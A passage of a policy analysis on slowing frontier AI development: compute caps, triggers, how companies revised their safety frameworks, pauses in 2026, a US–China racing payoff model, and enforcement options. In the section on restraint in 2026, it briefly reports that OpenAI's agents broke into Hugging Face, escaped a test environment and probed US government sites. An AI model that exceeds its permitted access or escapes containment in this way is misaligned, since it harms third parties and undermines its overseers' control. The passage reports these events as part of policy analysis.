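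The estimates compare restricted development with development that runs smoothly at full speed. In 2026, however, OpenAI lost weeks to months in total to failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release (Parrack, 2026, *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*). If a slower company has fewer such setbacks, the restriction delays it by less than estimated. Pacing would then have less of a downside, but it would also provide less than the extra year some people are counting on.

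A cap that applied only in the United States could use up most of the country's lead over China if it lasted much longer than a year. AI Futures Project estimates that China is four to eight months behind in capability but would need about a year to catch up if American development halted, because much of its progress comes from copying American models and methods. Parrack is less worried because the United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China. The leading American company has perhaps 3.5 times as much as a Chinese counterpart, which might make its research 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. But a company can use that advantage only if the cap leaves it enough compute for research.

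More time also doesn't necessarily reduce risk. In Gan's economic model, taking compute from capabilities research gives safety knowledge longer to grow before each new capability arrives, but it also exposes society to each level of danger for longer.

The largest uncertainty is whether very rapid progress will happen at all. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) adapts the AI Futures Project's model by splitting research taste into two skills. One is choosing small experiments whose results hold up at large scale, which AI can practise because the outcome is easy to check. The other is recognising whether a better test score means a more useful model, which is much harder to check. If AI improves at the second skill as fast as at the first, the model predicts that AI will first outperform top experts at almost everything in June 2027. If it improves a sixth as fast, the date moves to February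 2029.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) goes further and assumes that better algorithms depend on growing compute for experiments, which rules out an intelligence explosion driven by software alone. In that model, if compute grows half as fast, the length of tasks AI can complete also grows half as fast, so a doubling time of seven months would become 14. A cap set at a fixed percentage of a company's compute would slow progress only for a while, because the company's total compute keeps growing.

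A sceptic who believes either of these models could accept a waiting period and lose little. The cap would look much worse, because it takes about a year whether or not there is any danger. The sceptic could also accept a trigger, because at today's speed a ten-week procedure needs only a few points of extra margin.

Someone who expects an explosion in 2027 can't rely on the same procedure. If a trigger went off on 1 April, the day the proposed Californian cap would begin, the restriction would take effect on 10 June. One member of AI Futures Project has a median forecast of May 2027 for fully automated AI research, and the others who wrote its analysis of the bill expect it later that year. Lifland and colleagues therefore fear that even a cap in force on 1 April would be "too little slowdown, too late".

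## Would companies and governments keep to a trigger?

Even a well-timed trigger achieves nothing if those who agreed to it back out. AI companies have published their own triggers since 2023, so there is some evidence about how they behave. Governments have no comparable record, because none has yet promised another that it would slow down AI.

### What companies promised

METR proposed the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first policy of this kind that September. The policy listed capability levels and the safeguards a model at each level would need, and implied that Anthropic would pause if it couldn't provide them in time. Sixteen companies at the 2024 Seoul summit agreed to publish similar policies, usually called safety frameworks. By December 2025, twelve companies had published one, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The Chinese developers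 Alibaba and DeepSeek had neither joined the agreement nor published a framework.

A few of these triggers are quite precise. OpenAI's trigger for automated AI research is met when an advance as large as the one from its o1 model to o3 takes a fifth of the time that such progress took in 2024, and that pace lasts for several months. Most of the others use phrases such as "meaningful uplift" without specifying an amount.

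Eight of the twelve frameworks contain conditions for halting development. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) examined how firm such promises are by scoring each framework on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A company got 0 per cent for a topic it didn't mention and 100 per cent for meeting the highest standard. "We may consider" scored lower than "we will". One researcher proposed each score and two others checked it.

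Anthropic came first with 34 per cent overall, just ahead of OpenAI with 33, and the median was 18. A company that copied the best answer to each criterion from its competitors would have scored 54 per cent, so firmer promises were clearly possible. On commitments to halt development, no company scored above 50 per cent:

| Company | Score | What weakens the commitment |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 50% | No promise to withdraw a model already in use |
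| Anthropic | 50% | Looser wording for decisions about release than for training |
| Meta | 50% | Applies only if the model would "uniquely enable" a threat |
| xAI | 50% | The company "may temporarily" shut a system down |
| The other eight | 25% or less | Mostly vague or missing commitments |

Under Meta's wording, a company wouldn't have to stop if a rival finished an equally dangerous model in the same week, because neither model would uniquely enable anything. A careless rival could also keep Meta's trigger from applying by releasing such a model first. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind also had clauses that compared their risks with their competitors'. Companies want such clauses because a fixed threshold puts them at a disadvantage against rivals without one, but if they all judge themselves by each other, their standards can fall together.

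These scores measure what companies wrote, and their practice may be better or worse. For example, xAI released Grok 4 without the usual document describing its tests, although it had promised to share its results.

### How the promises changed

Several companies rewrote their frameworks as their models improved:

| Date | Company | Main change | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | OpenAI | Might release a "critical risk" model if a rival already had | Sharper focus on the main risks, and clearer requirements |
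| August 2025 | xAI | Dropped a promise of outside tests of its safeguards | No clear reason |
| During 2025 | Google DeepMind | Removed the figure of a twofold speed-up from its AI research threshold | No clear reason |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | Dropped the implied promise to pause, but added regular risk reports | Unclear thresholds, politics and competition |
| August 2026 | OpenAI | Began a rewrite and added monitoring and security | Models near or at its highest threshold |

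Fortune (2025) reports that before OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, it had ruled out releasing any model above "medium risk". OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presents the revision as a stronger set of requirements. Both descriptions can be right, because a company can define its safeguards more clearly while allowing itself to release more dangerous models.

xAI's case is harder to defend. Its February 2025 draft contained specific capability thresholds. Grok 4, released in July, exceeded the ones for hacking, and the final version in August no longer contained them.

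Anthropic (2026) wrote that its thresholds had proved far more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests didn't prove that the risk was high either. It supported a long trial in a real laboratory, but more powerful models were available before such studies ended. The company also blamed a political climate hostile to regulation. Some safeguards were beyond any single company, such as security against the most capable state hackers, which the research organisation RAND considered "currently not possible".

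Competition was also part of the reason. An executive said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, adds that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare a threshold reached, because that would lead to expensive safeguards or a pause. Karnofsky, whose 2024 paper had recommended if-then commitments, led the rewrite.

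Anthropic's promise to pause had been weaker than many people thought. In 2023 the company allowed itself to loosen its rules only in an "extreme emergency". The second version of its policy, in October 2024, also allowed this whenever a rival was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund had already thought a pause unlikely, and prefer an honest policy to a promise that the company wouldn't keep. But *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by thezvi, reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments.

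For anyone designing a trigger, Anthropic's ability to change the rule by itself matters more than whether it broke its word. It changed the rule before reaching the levels at which the rule would have become very burdensome. This is the time inconsistency problem that Kydland and Prescott described. Anthropic (2026) lists four further revisions by 8 July.

Some of Anthropic's commitments did get stronger. It now publishes a risk report every three to six months. These reports also cover internal models that pose significant extra risks, and METR reviewed parts of one in the autumn. Anthropic promises to keep its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons whatever its competitors do. It also plans to publish a policy framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

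### Restraint in 2026

In the same year, two companies held back their own models. Published triggers had little to do with it:

| Date | Action | Cause | Did a published trigger require it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| July and August | OpenAI pauses some training for two weeks and puts its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold | A break-in by its agents, and signs of a new hacking ability | Partly |
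| Late September | OpenAI pauses training of its latest models | More incidents involving its agents | No |
| Late September | OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results in alignment tests | No |
| November | Anthropic delays its next main training run by at least six weeks | A decision to require better security and alignment | No |
| November | Anthropic adopts a 14-day waiting period | An experiment with a speed limit | No, but it creates a rule for later models |

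OpenAI's summer pause is the closest example of a trigger that worked. Under the company's *Preparedness Framework*, a model that reaches the "Critical" level needs safeguards during development, even if the company doesn't intend to release it. On 7 August OpenAI concluded that its Astra model might have reached that level for hacking. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the company then extended its monitoring to every use of Astra with tools, and kept many Astra jobs paused until it could move them to more secure systems. The monitoring uses about 20 per cent as much computing power as the work it monitors, so OpenAI gave up substantial computing power to do this.

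But OpenAI had first stopped work immediately after its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July, before it reached any conclusion about the threshold. The trigger therefore extended a pause that an accident had started. OpenAI also announced that it would revise the framework, most of which dates from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The revision may well make the framework stricter, but OpenAI alone will decide what changes.

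Despite the security improvements from the summer, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment again in September (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*). The company said it would resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*), but no outsider could have told when it had met that condition.

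Days later, OpenAI gave up the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, September 2026) cites OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, as saying that the model fell short of company standards. Those standards were internal, so this was again a judgement made at the time. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November.

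*Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company, without waiting for an accident, paused the general release of new frontier models as well as delaying its next training run. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that it would postpone the training further if necessary. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished one round of pre-training and would have used the chips for later stages anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose such a deception. An audited record of the company's compute would settle the matter without a whistleblower.

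*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's shares rose on the news, less than two weeks after its stock market debut. Investors may therefore punish restraint less than companies fear, although one day's trading is weak evidence.

The waiting period could become a real trigger. It applies to each new model that "advances the frontier", and its length is fixed. But Anthropic decides which models meet that description and can end the experiment at any time.

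Companies were more willing to stop than their frameworks suggested, but they stopped only for weeks and on terms they set themselves. OpenAI stopped mostly after accidents that had already damaged its reputation. Nobody has yet seen a company obey a trigger when doing so would mean losing its lead.

### Why rival states race

Countries face a similar problem, but they have no common government to enforce a rule. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) uses game theory to explain why one country can't solve this problem by slowing down alone.

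A small example makes the incentive clear. Suppose that if AI goes well, the United States and China share benefits worth 100. They get 50 each if they stay level, but a country that gets ahead takes 80 and leaves the other 20. A disaster leaves both with nothing. Its chance is 10 per cent if both pace, 30 per cent if only one races, and 40 per cent if both race. A country's expected result is its share multiplied by the chance of avoiding disaster, so racing alone is worth 80 × 0.7 = 56. In each cell, the American result comes first:

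| | China paces | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States paces | 45, 45 | 14, 56 |
| United States races | 56, 14 | 30, 30 |

If China paces, the United States gets 56 by racing and 45 by pacing. If China races, the United States gets 30 by racing and 14 by pacing. Racing is better in both cases, and the same is true for China, so both race and get 30 each instead of the 45 each would get if both paced. A promise to pace isn't enough to prevent this, because each side gains by breaking it.

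The result depends on how dangerous the leaders think AI is. Racing alone is worse than pacing together if

80 × (1 − r) < 45,

where r is the chance of disaster when only one side races. That requires r to be above about 44 per cent. At 50 per cent, racing alone would bring only 40, and each country would prefer to pace as long as it was sure that the other did too. Inspections could then be enough to keep both honest. At 30 per cent, an agreement also needs a penalty for cheating. Given Trump's doubts about the danger, a penalty looks necessary for now.

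### How much can the United States afford to slow down?

Amodei wrote in November that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. AI Futures Project puts the lead at four to eight months and estimates that China would need about a year to close it if American development stopped. At that rate, each month of an American halt would shorten the lead by about 10 to 20 days, and a six-week halt by the whole American industry would shorten it by two to four weeks.

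A short halt would reduce the United States' lead over China by less than the length of the halt, because Chinese companies would have less to copy. But Lifland wants many years of slowdown, which is longer than any estimate of the lead, so it would probably require an international agreement.

Parrack, of Forethought, thinks America's lead over China in models matters less than its nine-to-one lead in computing power, because compute can also run AI workers for the economy and the armed forces. If China had one unit of compute and used half of it for research, an American company could match that research with half a unit. The United States would then have 8.5 units left for other uses, 17 times China's 0.5. If three American companies each matched China's research, the country would still have 15 times as much left as China.

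Whether the United States could afford a cap depends on how individual companies compare. Take Parrack's estimate of a 3.5-fold advantage for a leading American company, and suppose that its Chinese counterpart uses 66 per cent of its compute for capabilities research, like the company in Larsen and Dean's illustration, while their cap holds the American one to 15 per cent. The American company then has

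(3.5 × 15) / 66 = 0.8

times as much research compute. If research speed grows with the square root of compute, its research is about 11 per cent slower. China would gain on it by little more than a month a year, apart from anything it copied or stole.

Parrack considers three ways the compute argument could fail. In one, China pools its chips in a single project while American companies keep theirs separate. If five American companies shared the country's compute equally, each would have 1.8 times as much as the Chinese project. Under the cap, however, each company's research would be only about 64 per cent as fast as the Chinese project's. An American government that wanted to use a cap would therefore need a way to lift it quickly, or to combine the companies' research in an emergency.

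Export controls on chips might also fail. If China's compute tripled relative to America's, a capped American company would do research about half as fast as its Chinese counterpart. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, a December analysis, describes American policy as undecided between enforcing the controls strictly and trading them away, with something in between more likely than either. Amodei wants to keep the controls while negotiating with China, which would protect the compute advantage that lets American companies slow down without falling behind.

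The last objection is that the United States might slow down too much by mistake and fall behind. Parrack's case for pacing includes two answers. The first is that with more chips, the United States could give up part of its lead to improve safety and still match Chinese research using a fraction of its compute. The second is that its present lead isn't secure, because a rival could steal a model or copy its methods overnight, and companies are not on track to keep out a determined state. The first answer depends on good intelligence about Chinese progress, because extra compute wouldn't help much if the United States noticed too late that it had fallen behind.

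### What the United States and China agreed in 2026

Trump and Xi agreed in September to share information about the dangers of AI and coordinate efforts to keep it safe, according to Condon. The White House announced a hotline for reporting AI incidents. It also announced a regular dialogue between the two governments, Axios reported that month in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*.

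The two leaders discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were necessary, but gave no details. The Chinese account said that AI should remain "always under human control" (Thorbecke, December 2026, *The AI arms race has a new front*). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements released after the talks (November 2026, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*).

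None of this limits how fast either country may develop AI. The oral promise concerns the use of AI in war, so both countries could keep it while racing to build more capable models. The hotline is more useful for a future trigger because it could carry the first report of a serious incident, but the governments haven't said what either would have to do after such a report.

A limit would also have to suit both sides. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China won't accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place, and that the United States should be ready to threaten throttling to get a mutual deal. In the payoff table, such a threat would work by reducing China's gain from racing.

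The choice of trigger determines who benefits from a deal. A shared limit on capability would stop American companies first and let Chinese ones catch up. A shared cap on the percentage of compute used for research would preserve the American advantage in chips. On Parrack's argument, Washington would find the percentage cap attractive for the same reason Beijing would resist it. Negotiators might have to combine the two, with a percentage cap at first and a shared capability limit later.

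### Ways to make a trigger binding

The simplest way to stop a company from changing its own trigger is to put the trigger into law. California's SB 53 goes some way towards this by requiring large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The penalty for a violation is up to $1 million, which a company with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in about every ten minutes. Stelling and colleagues add that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation.

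A company that can be fined for breaking its own rules also has a reason to write weaker ones. Anthropic and OpenAI have both published separate frameworks for legal purposes. OpenAI (2026) says its older framework includes internal practices that go beyond current legal requirements. Regulators may therefore find it hard to enforce the most ambitious promises. The EU's code of practice limits this problem by requiring signatories to define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that their model hasn't reached. A law could go further and set the levels.

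A legislature can repeal a trigger too, but only in public. In a poll that josefely cites, 64 per cent of American adults thought AI was developing too fast and 8 per cent too slowly, so legislators who repeal a trigger might lose votes.

Liability for false disclosures works better for statements of fact than for statements of intention. A court can establish whether a company used 15 or 25 per cent of its compute for research more easily than whether its executives sincerely believed their safeguards were adequate. The penalty also has to allow for the chance of escaping detection. If breaking a cap is worth $1 billion to a company and auditors have a one-in-five chance of catching it, only a penalty above $5 billion will deter it. The daily fine in California's SB 27 would, on its own, come to only $365 million a year.

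Embedded evaluators can make detection more likely. They could also declare that a model has reached a threshold, which would remove the company's incentive to ignore the evidence. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators, and the White House Accord provides for outside assessment across the industry. But none of the twelve frameworks that Stelling and colleagues examined promised to let outside assessors publish their findings without interference, and evaluators who need a company's permission to speak can't hold it to a trigger.

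Reciprocity helps when companies would accept a limit if their rivals did. Anthropic now promises to make a significant effort to match a competitor's more effective safeguards if the cost is similar. This can raise standards, but only after a competitor has adopted better safeguards. Companies could avoid waiting for one another by signing a pledge that, like many treaties, takes effect only when all the leading developers have signed. A company that signed early would not be bound before its rivals, and one that refused would be visibly responsible for the delay.

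The strongest form of reciprocity between states is a clause that releases one side if the other breaks the rule. Suppose the payoff table shows the results for each month. A country that cheats gets 56 a month instead of 45, a gain of 11, until the other notices. Then both race, and the cheater gets 15 a month less than it would have under the agreement. If detection takes three months, cheating gains 33, and the later losses outweigh this if the agreement would have lasted more than about two months after detection. The clause therefore deters cheating until roughly the last five months of an agreement, so governments should renew the agreement well before it expires.

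The threat of a race after cheating is discovered works only if the cheater's head start doesn't last. If three months of secret work could produce a decisive advantage, that threat wouldn't deter cheating, and inspectors would have to detect it within days.

A release clause can also end an agreement by mistake. If inspectors wrongly report a violation in 2 per cent of months, and each report frees the other side from its commitments, the agreement has only a 30 per cent chance of lasting five years. Requiring two independent signs in the same month, each with that error rate, would raise the chance to about 98 per cent, but it would also delay the response to real cheating. A milder clause would let the injured side only match the violation. If one country used 20 per cent of its compute for research under a 15 per cent cap, the other could do the same until inspectors had resolved the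 dispute.
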